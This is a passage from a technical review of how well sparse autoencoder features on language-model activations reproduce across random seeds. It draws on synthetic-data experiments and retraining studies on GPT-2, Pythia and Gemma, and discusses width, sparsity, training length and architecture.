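The networks of Safran and Shamir are the clearest example of worse minima. Runs either reached a loss close to zero or got stuck well above it, at an average of 0.02 to 0.033 for networks of matching size. No run ended with a loss between 0.001 and 0.01.

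In a large SAE, the same cause could produce almost no difference in loss between runs. Suppose that each of 16,384 latents independently has a 10% chance of getting stuck, and that each stuck latent adds the same small amount to the loss. A run would then have about 1,638 stuck latents, give or take 38, so the excess loss would typically vary by only about 2% between runs, even though different latents were stuck in each. Equal losses therefore don't prove that the solutions are equally good. A clear gap between runs that have stopped improving would be stronger evidence, because it would mean that at least one of them is not at the global minimum.

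Few studies report losses for individual SAE runs. Paulo and Belrose report none, so their local-optima explanation remains untested. Sun and colleagues report nearly equal final losses in their photograph experiment but do not compare the dictionaries. Other studies give one figure for each type of SAE, which supports only indirect conclusions.

Unfinished training clearly causes some of the disagreement between seeds, since Lim and colleagues found much better agreement after 1 billion tokens than after 50 million. It doesn't seem to cause all of it, because the unstable share that Gerasimov and colleagues measured levelled off at about 8% by 10 billion tokens.

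Tang and colleagues offer some evidence that standard training does not reach the best available loss. They trained an SAE with 131,072 latents on Llama 3.1 8B for 30,000 steps, and a version that resampled dead latents after 5,000 steps ended with a lower loss. They interpret this as an escape from spurious minima, but the result could also occur if the standard run was still improving slowly when training ended.

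The results of Nelson and colleagues also have two possible explanations. On Pythia-160M, their SAE with a more powerful, multistep encoder had a lower reconstruction error than a standard TopK SAE (0.148 against 0.166), but its dictionaries agreed slightly less across seeds, with a mean matched cosine of 0.797 against 0.813. They conclude that the remaining obstacle is optimization. The more flexible encoder could equally have increased the number of dictionaries that perform about equally well. Comparing the losses of the separate runs would help distinguish the two explanations.

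Two findings are more direct evidence of multiple good solutions. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), SAEs trained to reconstruct activations learned similar features from different seeds, but SAEs trained only to preserve the language model's output learned quite different ones. This suggests that many sets of features can produce the same output. Gerasimov and colleagues built new SAEs from the features that recurred most often across their runs, and after brief training the new SAEs explained nearly as much variance as the originals. The features specific to one seed were therefore not needed to reach that level of reconstruction.

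## Experiments on synthetic data with known features

When two SAEs trained on a language model learn different dictionaries, nobody can check which one is closer to the truth. Synthetic data allow this check because the experimenter chooses the true feature directions. The experimenter builds each activation vector by adding up a few of these directions, then trains several SAEs on the vectors, each with a different seed. Recovery measures how well each learned dictionary matches the true one, and agreement measures how well the learned dictionaries match each other.

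Song and colleagues measure agreement with PW-MCC, and they measure recovery by applying the same formula to a learned dictionary and the true one. If the two dictionaries differ in size, the average covers only as many pairs as the smaller one has columns.

With equal sizes, two runs that both recover the true features very well must also agree with each other. If a latent from each run has a cosine of 0.97 with the same true feature, each lies within about 14 degrees of it, so the two latents are at most about 28 degrees apart and their cosine is at least 0.88. If both cosines are 0.75, the same argument guarantees a cosine of only 0.125 between the latents. Two runs can also agree without recovering the true features, because they can learn the same wrong dictionary.

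### As many latents as features

Song and colleagues began with their toy problem, which has 16 features in 8 dimensions and three active features per sample. The data in this problem almost certainly determine the dictionary. They drew the features' strengths from a bell curve centred on zero and trained TopK SAEs with $k=3$ and standard SAEs (ReLU with an L1 penalty). Each SAE had 16 latents, and they trained each type with five seeds.

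The TopK SAEs reached a recovery of 0.97, while the standard SAEs peaked at 0.72 and then fell to 0.63. In both cases, agreement followed recovery during training and ended close to it. Song and colleagues conclude that agreement can serve as a proxy for recovery when the true features are unknown.

The standard SAE's score of 0.63 is close to no recovery at all, since a rough calculation gives about 0.6 for the best matching of two random dictionaries of this shape. The test may also have been unfair to the standard SAE. Half of the true strengths are negative, but ReLU latents can't take negative values, so the SAE would need a separate latent for the opposite of each feature, and it doesn't have enough latents for that. The TopK encoder in the paper's proofs avoids this problem by keeping the scores with the largest absolute values, along with their signs.

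TopK also did best in a larger test with only positive strengths. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used 3,200 random features in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at a time, and gave each SAE 3,200 latents and the correct sparsity. When all features were equally frequent, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs (which train nested dictionaries of increasing size) recovered almost none, even though they explained about 67% of the variance. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK allows fewer alternative solutions because it strictly limits the number of active latents on every input.

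### More latents than features, or fewer

When an SAE is trained on a language model, its number of latents will rarely equal the unknown number of features. Song and colleagues tested TopK SAEs with too few and too many latents, keeping $k$ equal to the true number of active features.

| Regime | True features | Latents | Active features | Recovery | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched | 16 | 16 | 3 | 0.97 | about the same |
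| Redundant | 80 | 160 | 8 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| Compressive | 800 | 80 | 8 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

Spare latents can lower agreement between runs without harming recovery. For example, suppose there are two perpendicular features and four latents. One run learns three copies of the first feature and one of the second, while another learns one copy of the first and three of the second.

- Each run contains both features exactly, so recovery is 1 in both.
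- One-to-one matching pairs one copy of each feature across the runs, with a cosine of 1.
- The two leftover copies in the first run can only pair with leftover copies of the other feature, with a cosine of 0.
- Agreement is therefore $(1+1+0+0)/4=0.5$.

Under the nearest-neighbour rule, all four latents would have a perfect match.

Song and colleagues call this selection ambiguity, meaning that several latents are about equally good matches for one true feature, and which of them get matched varies between runs. In their redundant SAEs, latents ranked well below the 80th still had high cosines with true features, as near-copies would. Recovery also averages over only the 80 best-matched latents, while agreement averages over all 160. If 80 pairs matched across runs at 0.95, the other 80 would need to average only 0.59 to give the observed 0.77. An agreement of 0.77 is therefore compatible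 with every run having found every feature.

In the compressive regime, the SAE has one latent for every ten features, so it must blend features or ignore most of them. Its scores in the table are modest, and even these overstate how well it does. Song and colleagues repeated this setting with 20-dimensional activations and twice as many samples, and got a recovery of 0.742 and an agreement of 0.621. Both results are only slightly above chance. In 20 dimensions, a random direction has an absolute cosine of about 0.67 with the nearest of 800 others (the approximate formula for chance matches gives too high a value in so small a space), and two random dictionaries of 80 latents would agree at about 0.5.

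Agreement can also improve without an improvement in recovery. When Song and colleagues divided the 800 features into 100 groups and drew each sample's features from a single group, agreement rose from 0.621 to 0.665 while recovery stayed near 0.74.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built a larger and more realistic compressive test, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions and SAEs of 4,096 latents. Some features tend to occur together, and many form trees in which a child feature can be active only when its parent is. None of the five architectures they tested recovered the features perfectly. They scored each latent as a detector of its best-matching feature using F1, which penalises both misses and false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect detector. The best architecture averaged about 0.88. Logistic regression, trained with the true labels on the same activations, averaged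 0.974, so the activations contained information that the SAEs did not extract.

The recovery scores in that test barely varied across five seeds, but the dictionaries may still have differed, since two runs can get the same score while recovering different features.

### Common and rare features

Word frequencies in natural language roughly follow a power law, known as Zipf's law, with a few very common words and a long tail of rare ones. To imitate this, Song and colleagues divided 800 features into 10 clusters of 80. Each sample draws one cluster, with a probability proportional to $1/i$ for the cluster of rank $i$, then eight features from it. An SAE with $F=80$ latents divided them among the clusters roughly as

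$$D_i \approx F\,\frac{p_i^{\beta}}{\sum_j p_j^{\beta}},\qquad \beta\approx1.34,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of cluster $i$ and $D_i$ is the number of latents matched to it. Because $\beta$ is above 1, common clusters get more than their proportional share. The most common cluster supplies 34% of the samples, which would earn it 27 latents in proportion, but the formula gives it 36. The rarest supplies 3.4% and gets fewer than 2. Recovery was correspondingly better for common clusters.

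A single dictionary can therefore be redundant for some features and compressive for others, depending on whether a cluster gets more or fewer latents than it has features. The 10-cluster experiment can't show the redundant case, since all 80 latents together would only just cover one cluster. Song and colleagues' largest model can show it, with 50,000 clusters of eight features (400,000 in total) and an SAE with 1,000 latents. If the same exponent applied there, the most common cluster would get nearly 70 latents for its eight features, the cluster of rank 22 would get about eight, and clusters beyond about rank 115 would get less than one each.

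Matched latents in this model agreed better across runs if they fired more often. The pattern was weak with 80 or 160 latents and strong with 10,000. Matched features in Pythia-160M show the same trend, although it could have other causes. Rare features in the synthetic model are hard to learn because of scarce training data as well as too few latents. With 100,000 training samples, a cluster of rank 10,000 appears about once, so an SAE would have little chance of learning its features however many latents it had.

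Korznikov and colleagues found a similar bias when they varied how often their 3,200 features were active, from about three times per million samples for the rarest to about 6% of samples for the most common. TopK's recovery fell from 99.9% to 43%, and the other three architectures recovered 7 to 9% of the features, almost all of them among the most frequent. Explained variance was 0.71 for all four architectures, so it did not reflect the difference in recovery.

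### Features that share a plane

Gerasimov and colleagues tested whether the arrangement of the features could itself cause seed dependence. Their dictionary has 100 features in 32 dimensions. Eighty point in generic directions, and the other 20 all lie in one two-dimensional plane. Each activation is the sum of eight features, all with strength 1, and the SAEs are TopK with $k=8$.

The 20 features lie in a plane, and any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, so this dictionary fails the spark condition. When two or more of the features are active together, many other combinations of directions can produce the same sum. Gerasimov and colleagues predicted that an SAE would recover the plane but not the individual features.

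The generic features reappeared in nearly every run and closely matched the true features. The features in the plane reappeared with a probability of about 0.25 and matched the true features poorly. However, the latents representing them spanned subspaces that were clearly more similar across runs than a random baseline. The same pattern appeared with subspaces of other dimensions and other values of $k$.

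The figure of 0.25 is surprisingly low if runs differ only in which directions they choose within the plane. At a threshold of 0.7, a latent in the plane matches about a quarter of all directions there. If another run placed 20 latents in the plane at random, a given latent would have a match more than 99% of the time. Even with three evenly spaced latents, it would have a match about three times in four. Many of the learned latents must therefore point partly out of the plane, so runs also differ in how they mix the plane with other directions.

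The data still contain information about the individual features. In about a third of the samples, only one of the 20 is active, and its contribution is then exactly the feature itself. Gerasimov and colleagues used this in a diagnostic:

- They selected samples on which exactly one unstable latent fired.
- To each sample's reconstruction error they added back that latent's contribution, which leaves approximately the true feature.
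- They grouped the resulting vectors into 20 clusters and replaced the unstable decoder columns with the cluster centres.

The new columns matched the true features much better, but the procedure requires the number of such features, 20, as an input. Retraining the encoder around the new columns didn't improve explained variance, so the more accurate dictionary had no advantage in reconstruction, which is the only thing a TopK SAE's main loss measures.

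### The wrong number of active latents

Song and colleagues also varied $k$ in a matched setting with 40 features, 40 latents and eight active features. Recovery peaked at $k=8$ and fell steeply at smaller $k$ and gently at larger $k$. However, the activations also had eight dimensions. Almost any eight columns can reproduce every vector in such a space, so the peak could reflect the dimension rather than the number of active features.

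Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, trained BatchTopK SAEs on synthetic data with 50 perpendicular features in 100 dimensions, an average of 11 of them active at a time. Some features tended to occur together and others tended not to. The SAEs had an average of 5, 11 or 18 active latents. At 11, the SAE learned the true features. At 18, it learned many correct latents and some mixtures of features. At 5, every latent was a mixture.

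The reason is that a latent can partly make up for features the SAE has no room to represent. Suppose two perpendicular features each have strength 1, the second appears in half of the inputs that contain the first, and only one latent can fire. If that latent points exactly at the first feature, the average squared error is 0.5. Turning it 32 degrees toward the second lowers the error to 0.19. In the 50-feature model with only five active latents, the trained SAE had an error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE built from the true features.

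*Sparse but Wrong* proves that the true dictionary isn't a local minimum of the loss when $k$ is too low. In a smaller model with five features and an average of two active, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started training at the true dictionary and allowed 1.8 active latents on average, and training moved away from it. The latents for four of the features gained a component of the fifth, which was positive if the fifth feature tended to occur with the other four and negative if it tended to occur without them. Changing the seed can't fix this, because the loss favours the wrong features.

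Correcting $k$ later in training helps if it started too high, but not if it started too low. In the 50-feature model, SAEs that began with 20 active latents and gradually moved to 11 ended with the correct features, while those that began with 2 still had many incorrect latents at the end.

To choose $k$ on real activations, Song and colleagues suggest training at several values and looking for high agreement between seeds. If in doubt, they prefer a $k$ somewhat too high, about 1.2 to 1.5 times the estimated number of active features. But seeds may also agree when $k$ is too low, because the correlations between features then determine which mixtures of features lower the loss, and separate runs may learn the same mixtures. Song and colleagues list high agreement with poor reconstruction as a warning sign. On GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found the fewest unstable features at the smallest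 $k$ they tried, so choosing by stability alone would have favoured that value whether or not it was correct.

*Sparse but Wrong* proposes a check that needs only one run, which is to compute the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of latents in the same dictionary. Latents that mix in the same feature overlap, which raises this average. In the 50-feature model, the average was lowest at the true value of 11.

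### From synthetic data to language models

Synthetic experiments show that spare latents, too few latents, rare features and features in a shared plane can each be enough to make runs disagree, even when the activations are sparse sums of fixed directions. Low agreement on a language model is therefore not enough to identify which one is responsible. Each mechanism has to be tested through its other predictions, such as a reproducible subspace behind the unstable features. Gerasimov and colleagues say their model doesn't prove that every unstable feature in a real SAE arises from the mechanism it describes.

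Known features also let researchers test the measures themselves. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, trained 35 SAEs on the SynthSAEBench data and checked whether common quality scores rose with recovery of the known features. One score measures how well removing latents corrects a biased classifier. When the test removed many latents, this score fell as recovery improved.

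Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call their benchmark a lower-bound test, arguing that an architecture that fails when features are linear directions by construction is unlikely to work on a real model. This argument assumes that real activations are at least as hard in every other respect. They acknowledge that nobody knows how strongly a language model's features are correlated, and that real networks may have properties no one has thought to include.

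The comparison between TopK and BatchTopK suggests that results on synthetic data may not carry over to language models. With 3,200 equally frequent synthetic features, TopK recovered nearly all of them and BatchTopK almost none. On GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found nearly identical shares of unstable features, 9.8% for TopK and 9.7% for BatchTopK, so whatever made BatchTopK fail on the synthetic data seems to have little effect on its seed dependence on GPT-2.

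## Retraining experiments on language models

Experiments on language models can measure how well separate SAEs agree, but not how well they recover the true features. Most of the figures for SAEs that differ only in their seed come from four studies. The table gives their main results, all for TopK SAEs.

| Study | Activations | Latents | Training tokens | Runs | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
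| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M, sixth MLP | 32,768 | 8 billion | 9 | 42% shared by two runs |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M, residual stream, layer 8 | 16,384 | 500 million | 3 | PW-MCC of about 0.80 |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, residual stream, layer 7 | 16,384 | 1 billion | 96 | 52% stable, 10% unstable |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70m, residual stream, layer 3 | 8,192 | 1 billion | 3 | 64% stable at $k=64$ |

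### How much two runs share

The 42% on Pythia-160M and the 30% on Llama 3 8B, where the SAEs had 131,072 latents, each come from a single pair of runs. Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia-160M and compared all 36 pairs. About 35% of the latents in a typical run had no match in any of the other eight.

If every latent had the same independent 42% chance of matching in each other run, only $0.58^8$, or about 1.3%, would fail all eight times, far less than the observed share. Latents must therefore differ greatly in how repeatable they are. Of the 58% that fail in one comparison, about three in five fail in all eight. The share found in only one run fell slowly as Paulo and Belrose added seeds, and a power law with a constant offset fitted the decline much better than one without. The offset suggests that some latents would remain unmatched no matter how many runs were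 added.

The 96 runs on GPT-2 show the same split more directly, since only 38% of the features lie between the stable and unstable groups.

The four headline figures look inconsistent, partly because they count different things. A fairer comparison is the share of features that reappear in any one other run:

- On GPT-2, the average reappearance probability is about 0.75.
- On Pythia-70m, 64% of features matched in both of the other seeds. Counting those that matched in only one as well gives roughly 70% for an average pair.
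- On Pythia-160M, Song and colleagues found that 83% of matched pairs had a cosine above 0.58, which is a looser threshold than the usual 0.7.

The 42% from Paulo and Belrose is low compared with these. Short training can't explain it, because their runs were the longest in the table. Width doesn't seem to explain it either, because Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs of the same width (32,768 latents) on the residual stream of Pythia-160M and found 57% of features stable and only 10% unstable at layer 7. The two likely causes left are that Paulo and Belrose used MLP outputs and that they required the encoder rows to match as well as the decoder columns. The published figures don't show how much each contributes.

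### Dictionary size

The highest agreement comes from the smallest dictionary. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) trained an SAE with only 15 latents on ORZ-7B, a language model that learned step-by-step reasoning through reinforcement learning. They averaged the activations over each sentence so that each latent would represent a type of reasoning step. They repeated the training with five seeds and matched latents one to one between every pair of runs. On average, 14 of the 15 latents (93.3%) matched, and the mean cosine similarity was 0.886. The runs agreed this well even though they stopped after different numbers of passes through the data, ranging from 17 to 35.

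Venhoff and colleagues describe an SAE this small as a clustering method. Their result is good evidence that a coarse grouping of reasoning steps is repeatable, but it provides little evidence about whether a dictionary of thousands of narrow features is repeatable.

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* covers the range in between. Its SAEs use vectors from gemini-embedding-2, a Google model that turns a whole text into 3,072 numbers.

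| Latents | $k$ | Matched between runs | Number matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 91.8% | about 470 |
| 4,096 | 32 | 87.0% | about 3,560 |
| 32,768 | 64 | 54.5% | about 17,860 |

The matched share falls as the dictionary grows, but the number of matched features rises. Going from 4,096 to 32,768 latents adds about 14,300 matched features and 14,400 unmatched ones. Width may not explain the whole decline, because $k$ also doubled between these sizes, and a larger $k$ lowers agreement in TopK SAEs.

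The paper's theory could explain this pattern. It predicts that a small dictionary learns the most common features and that a larger one keeps them while adding rarer ones. To test this, the study looked for the features of its 4,096-latent SAE in five larger SAEs, with up to 131,072 latents, and found 72.6% of them in all five. A wider dictionary therefore seems to keep most of the smaller one's features, and much of the disagreement comes from the features it adds.

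This changes how one might read Paulo and Belrose's conclusion that SAEs seem to diverge with scale. They also found less overlap in larger SAEs, but they measured the fraction of latents shared, which can fall while the number shared grows. Their Llama SAEs shared 30% of 131,072 latents, or about 39,000, while their Pythia SAEs shared 42% of 32,768, or about 14,000. Llama and Pythia are different models, so the comparison shows only that a lower percentage can go with a larger number.

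The effect of width is less regular on the residual stream. Gerasimov and colleagues trained TopK SAEs at three widths on three layers of three models. The table compares the narrowest and widest SAEs.

| Model and layer | Stable, 16,384 latents | Stable, 65,536 latents | Unstable, 16,384 latents | Unstable, 65,536 latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 4 | 33.9% | 38.7% | 21.9% | 8.8% |
| GPT-2, 7 | 44.7% | 43.2% | 8.0% | 5.1% |
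| GPT-2, 10 | 48.4% | 43.3% | 3.1% | 4.0% |
| Pythia-160M, 4 | 42.1% | 63.4% | 13.6% | 4.9% |
| Pythia-160M, 7 | 51.3% | 31.6% | 6.2% | 46.8% |
| Pythia-160M, 10 | 46.1% | 45.6% | 6.4% | 11.4% |
| Gemma-2 2B, 7 | 65.3% | 58.8% | 4.2% | 2.1% |
| Gemma-2 2B, 12 | 56.3% | 48.2% | 1.3% | 2.4% |
| Gemma-2 2B, 18 | 68.1% | 50.9% | 0.5% | 2.0% |

The stable share fell in seven of the nine settings, though in two of those by less than two points. The unstable share rose in five and fell in four. At layer 7 of both GPT-2 and Gemma, both shares fell, so a larger share of features reappeared in some runs but not others. The number of stable latents rose in all nine settings, by a factor of at least 2.4. Some of that increase could be duplication, since the nearest-neighbour rule lets several latents match the same partner.

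Layer 7 of Pythia-160M is the exception. Its unstable share was below 10% at 16,384 and 32,768 latents but 47% at 65,536. This sudden jump looks more like a training failure at that width than a gradual effect of size, although the figures aren't enough to establish the cause.

Small differences in this table may not be meaningful. For GPT-2 at layer 7 with 16,384 latents, the table lists 45% stable and 8% unstable, whereas the main experiment found 52% and 10% for the same layer and width.

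### The number of active latents

In three studies, runs of TopK SAEs shared fewer features when $k$ was larger. Paulo and Belrose found this on Pythia-160M. On GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found that the share of stable features fell from 62% at $k=32$ to 50% at $k=80$. Lim and colleagues tested the widest range of $k$, on Pythia-70m, where about 64% of features were stable at $k=64$, 56% at $k=128$ and 3% at $k=256$.

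The uniqueness theorems point in the same direction, since they need sparse codes to rule out alternative dictionaries.

The collapse at $k=256$ probably has more than one cause. These activations have 512 dimensions, so the SAE could use half as many latents on each token as there are dimensions. Most of its latents are also dead, unlike at smaller $k$. Only about 2,500 still work, and 256 of them fire on each token, so the average working latent fires on about a tenth of all tokens, compared with less than 1% at $k=64$. An SAE whose latents fire that often is hardly sparse, so its low agreement is weak evidence about SAEs with the sparsity that researchers normally use. Longer training didn't raise its stable share, which stayed close to zero from 50 million tokens to 1 billion.

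### Layers and models

In GPT-2, agreement improves with depth. At 16,384 latents, the unstable share falls from 22% at layer 4 to 8% at layer 7 and 3% at layer 10. In Gemma, the share is lower overall and also falls with depth. In Pythia, it doesn't fall consistently, and at the largest width it is highest in the middle of the three layers. Paulo and Belrose found a different pattern in Pythia's MLP outputs, with nearly constant overlap in the middle layers and less in the early layers and the last one.

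The type of activation also matters, but its effect varies by model. Paulo and Belrose found that MLP outputs gave more overlap than the residual stream in GPT-2 and in SmolLM, another small open model, but not in Pythia.

They also suggest that smaller models tend to have more shared features. But the Llama SAEs were four times as wide as those on Pythia-160M, so the effect of model size is hard to separate from that of dictionary size. Gerasimov and colleagues' results count against a simple effect of model size. Gemma-2 2B is by far the largest of their three models, yet at 16,384 latents it has the highest stable share and the lowest unstable share at comparable depths.

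One possible reason is that Gemma's activations have 2,304 dimensions and GPT-2's have 768, so an SAE with 16,384 latents has about 7 per dimension on Gemma and 21 on GPT-2. The gap narrows when the ratios are closer, but Gemma's stable share remains at least as high. It is 48 to 59% with 65,536 latents (28 per dimension), compared with 34 to 48% on GPT-2 with 21 per dimension.

Lim and colleagues kept the ratio fixed at 16 latents per dimension, with $k=64$, and measured activations halfway through each model. They found 67% of features stable in Pythia-160M after 1 billion tokens, compared with 56% in Pythia-410M and 57% in GPT-2 after 500 million tokens. Shorter training, as well as model size, could explain the difference between the two Pythia models. The GPT-2 figure is close to the 52% that Gerasimov and colleagues found one layer later, even though the two groups used different training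 text and different numbers of seeds.

### Longer training

Agreement between seeds improved with training in every study that tracked it. Song and colleagues followed seven types of SAE on Pythia-160M, and PW-MCC rose steadily for all of them. BatchTopK was still improving when training ended at about 250,000 steps.

Lim and colleagues found that progress at $k=64$ and $k=128$ followed an S-shaped curve, slow at first, then rapid, then levelling off. They also did a count restricted to features that fired often enough and matched in either both of the other seeds or neither. At $k=64$, 15% of these features were stable after 50 million tokens and 76% after 1 billion.

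Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable share of features on GPT-2 plateaued at about 8% at 10 billion tokens, only about a fifth lower than at 1 billion. The stable share kept rising, though more and more slowly, so the extra training mainly stabilized features that already reappeared in some runs.

Most training runs are much shorter than 10 billion tokens. Researchers usually judge whether a run is long enough by its reconstruction error, which is a poor guide to whether its features are repeatable because it levels off much earlier than repeatability does.

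The clearest evidence on language models comes from Ghosh and colleagues' comparison with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. One of their measures, loss recovered, tests how well the language model predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activations. It is 1 if predictions are as good as with the original activations, and 0 if they are as bad as when the activations are set to zero.

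| Training tokens | Shortfall in loss recovered | Features matched to the reference |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 0.007 | 2% |
| 25 million | 0.002 | 17% |
| 50 million | 0.002 | 29% |

These figures are for BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B. The shortfalls are averages over several SAE settings, and the matches use the strict rule that checks both encoder and decoder. After 5 million tokens, the SAE preserved the model's predictions almost as well as the reference did but shared hardly any of its features. The gap was smaller for ReLU SAEs, with 28% of features matched at 5 million tokens and 47% at 50 million.

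Some of the features that failed the strict test after 5 million tokens were still related to the reference. For two thirds of the latents, encoder and decoder matching gave the same partner, and the average decoder cosine was 0.454. These latents may have been moving toward their final directions but not yet reached them. However, the short and long runs probably started from the same weights, and that alone could make two latents each other's best match before either had learned much.

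Feature frequency helps explain why reconstruction settles first. A feature that occurs once in every 100,000 tokens appears about 50 times in 5 million training tokens and 5,000 times in 500 million. The reconstruction loss is an average over all tokens, so missing this feature barely changes it, and the SAE can reach a low loss long before it has learned many such features.

In the runs from *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders*, decoder similarity across seeds was still close to chance when reconstruction seemed to have converged. For anyone who wants repeatable features, it makes sense to track agreement between two seeds during training rather than stop when the reconstruction error levels off.

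### Changing the data as well

Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues kept the data and its order fixed, but two research groups training SAEs independently would usually use different text, or at least a different order. Lim and colleagues say they have not tested whether their stable features would remain stable if the order changed.

Ghosh and colleagues varied the amount of data instead, so their 29% isn't comparable with the 30% that two seeds shared on Llama.

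*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* compared SAEs trained on different collections of text. One comparison set Wikipedia-based datasets against all the others, and another split the datasets at random. With 16,384 latents and $k=64$, between 26% and 59% of features matched, depending on the pair. In the same study, SAEs trained on the same data matched on 87% of features at 4,096 latents and 54.5% at 32,768, so the figure at 16,384 probably lies between the two. Changing the training text therefore seems to reduce agreement further, in some cases by a lot.

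The overlap between different datasets is still far above that of principal components, which matched in at most 15% of cases and often not at all. Some features evidently don't depend on the exact choice of training text. Separating the effects of seed and data would require training with several seeds on each of several datasets, then comparing agreement within datasets with agreement between them.

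### ReLU or TopK

The studies disagree about which type of SAE is more repeatable. On GPT-2, Paulo and Belrose found more overlap between seeds for ReLU SAEs than for TopK, even with a similar number of active latents. Gated SAEs, a variant with an L1 penalty and a separate switch for each latent, also had more overlap than TopK. Paulo and Belrose note that earlier studies on GPT-2, which used ReLU SAEs with smaller dictionaries, found more than 90% of latents shared between seeds. Gerasimov and colleagues also found ReLU more stable on GPT-2. Song and colleagues found the reverse on Pythia-160M, where TopK and BatchTopK had the highest PW-MCC of the seven SAE types.

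An obvious suspicion is that ReLU SAEs agree well because they reconstruct badly. The GPT-2 results make it possible to check this:

| SAE | Average active latents | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| ReLU | 91 | 0.856 | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |

With about the same number of active latents, ReLU is much more stable but explains less variance. In the last two rows, explained variance is nearly equal and ReLU's stable share is still 14 points higher, so worse reconstruction doesn't fully explain its advantage. However, ReLU needs almost three times as many active latents to reach that level of reconstruction.

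Gerasimov and colleagues describe a trade-off between stability and reconstruction, while Song and colleagues saw no strong trade-off across the SAEs they studied. Both can be right, because raising $k$ in a TopK SAE improves reconstruction and lowers stability, but two different types of SAE can have the same reconstruction and different stability. In the GPT-2 comparison at equal explained variance, for example, the stable share was 60% for JumpReLU and 50% for TopK.

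The reversed ranking on Pythia-160M is harder to explain, though part of it may come from the measure. PW-MCC averages the cosines of all matched pairs, whereas the other two studies count the features that pass a threshold. If half of the latents in one SAE match at 0.95 and the other half at 0.2, while every latent in a second SAE matches at 0.65, the first SAE has the lower average (0.575 against 0.65). But half of its latents pass a threshold of 0.7, and none of the second SAE's do.

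Ghosh and colleagues' results are similar. The table shows the share of features in their 50-million-token SAEs that matched the reference at three thresholds.

| Threshold | ReLU, Qwen3-8B | BatchTopK, Qwen3-8B | ReLU, Pythia-160M | BatchTopK, Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 61.7% | 72.8% | 65.9% | 61.6% |
| 0.5 | 41.4% | 49.5% | 42.5% | 38.1% |
| 0.7 | 29.5% | 18.2% | 32.2% | 14.9% |

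On Qwen, BatchTopK leads at the two lower thresholds and ReLU leads at 0.7, so the ranking depends on the threshold. On Pythia-160M, ReLU leads at all three, although the gap shrinks from 17 points to 4. The choice of model therefore can't fully explain Song and colleagues' result, and the choice of measure may not either. This comparison is also limited, because it varies the data instead of the seed and may not hold sparsity fixed. On Gemma, some of the ReLU SAEs in the same study had about 1,400 active latents per token, while the BatchTopK SAEs had 80 or 160.

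Rarely active latents are a more direct explanation. Song and colleagues found that many latents in their ReLU SAEs seldom fired and agreed poorly, which lowered the average, while their TopK SAEs had few such latents. If a quarter of the latents in a ReLU SAE had a cosine of 0.1 and the rest had 0.9, its PW-MCC would be 0.70, below the 0.80 for TopK, even though most of its latents matched very well. The ReLU SAEs that Gerasimov and colleagues trained on GPT-2 can't have had so many poorly matched latents, because at most 0.6% of their features were unstable. So the two teams seem to have compared TopK with rather different ReLU SAEs.

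For each type of SAE, Song and colleagues tried a range of hyperparameters and kept the configuration with the highest PW-MCC. Their 0.80 is close to the best TopK score in their experiments, so a researcher who tuned for reconstruction might get a lower score. This procedure doesn't match the types on sparsity or reconstruction, both of which affect stability on GPT-2. The ranking could also change with longer training, since BatchTopK started behind Gated SAEs and later overtook them.

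For GPT-2, the evidence favours ReLU, because two groups reached the same result and it holds when matching either sparsity or reconstruction. It is uncertain whether the result extends to other models. Researchers could settle much of the question by scoring all the existing SAEs from these studies with both PW-MCC and the share above 0.7, with and without rarely firing latents.

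## What unstable features represent and how much they matter

In the main GPT-2 experiment, about one in ten features appeared in almost none of the other 95 runs. Such a feature could be noise, something real that most runs miss, or one piece of something that every run finds but divides differently.

### Removing features and measuring the damage

Gerasimov and colleagues tested how much unstable features matter by masking features, or setting their activations to zero before decoding. They masked either $N$ randomly chosen stable features or $4N$ unstable ones, and repeated each draw ten times. They masked more unstable features because these fire less often, on 0.18% of tokens on average compared with 0.44% for stable features.

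Masking the unstable features barely changed explained variance, while masking a quarter as many stable features lowered it much more. The researchers then replaced GPT-2's activations with the masked reconstructions and measured how well the model predicted the next token. Removing many unstable features worsened its predictions modestly, while removing far fewer stable ones worsened them much more.

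Low frequency can't fully explain the gap, because masking the unstable features removed about 1.6 times as many activations ($4\times0.18/0.44\approx1.6$) as masking the stable ones. Each activation of an unstable feature must therefore contribute less on average. Unstable features are also a small part of any one reconstruction. Based on their share of the dictionary and how often they fire, about 3 of the 64 latents active on a typical token are unstable, and about 38 are stable.

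### Word fragments and phrases

The two groups also get different explanations. Gerasimov and colleagues had the language model Qwen3-32B describe each feature, then counted certain words in the descriptions:

| Word in the explanation | Unstable features | Stable features |
|---|---|---|
| substring | 38.9% | 11.3% |
| starting | 27.6% | 5.2% |
| phrase | 4.1% | 32.0% |
| construction | 0.8% | 6.0% |

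One unstable feature fires on words that begin with "Tor", and another on words containing "cran", such as "cranberries" and "cranium". Stable features include one for reflexive pronouns and one for "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. After seeing 100 labelled explanations, GPT-5 sorted 100 new ones into stable and unstable with 88% accuracy.

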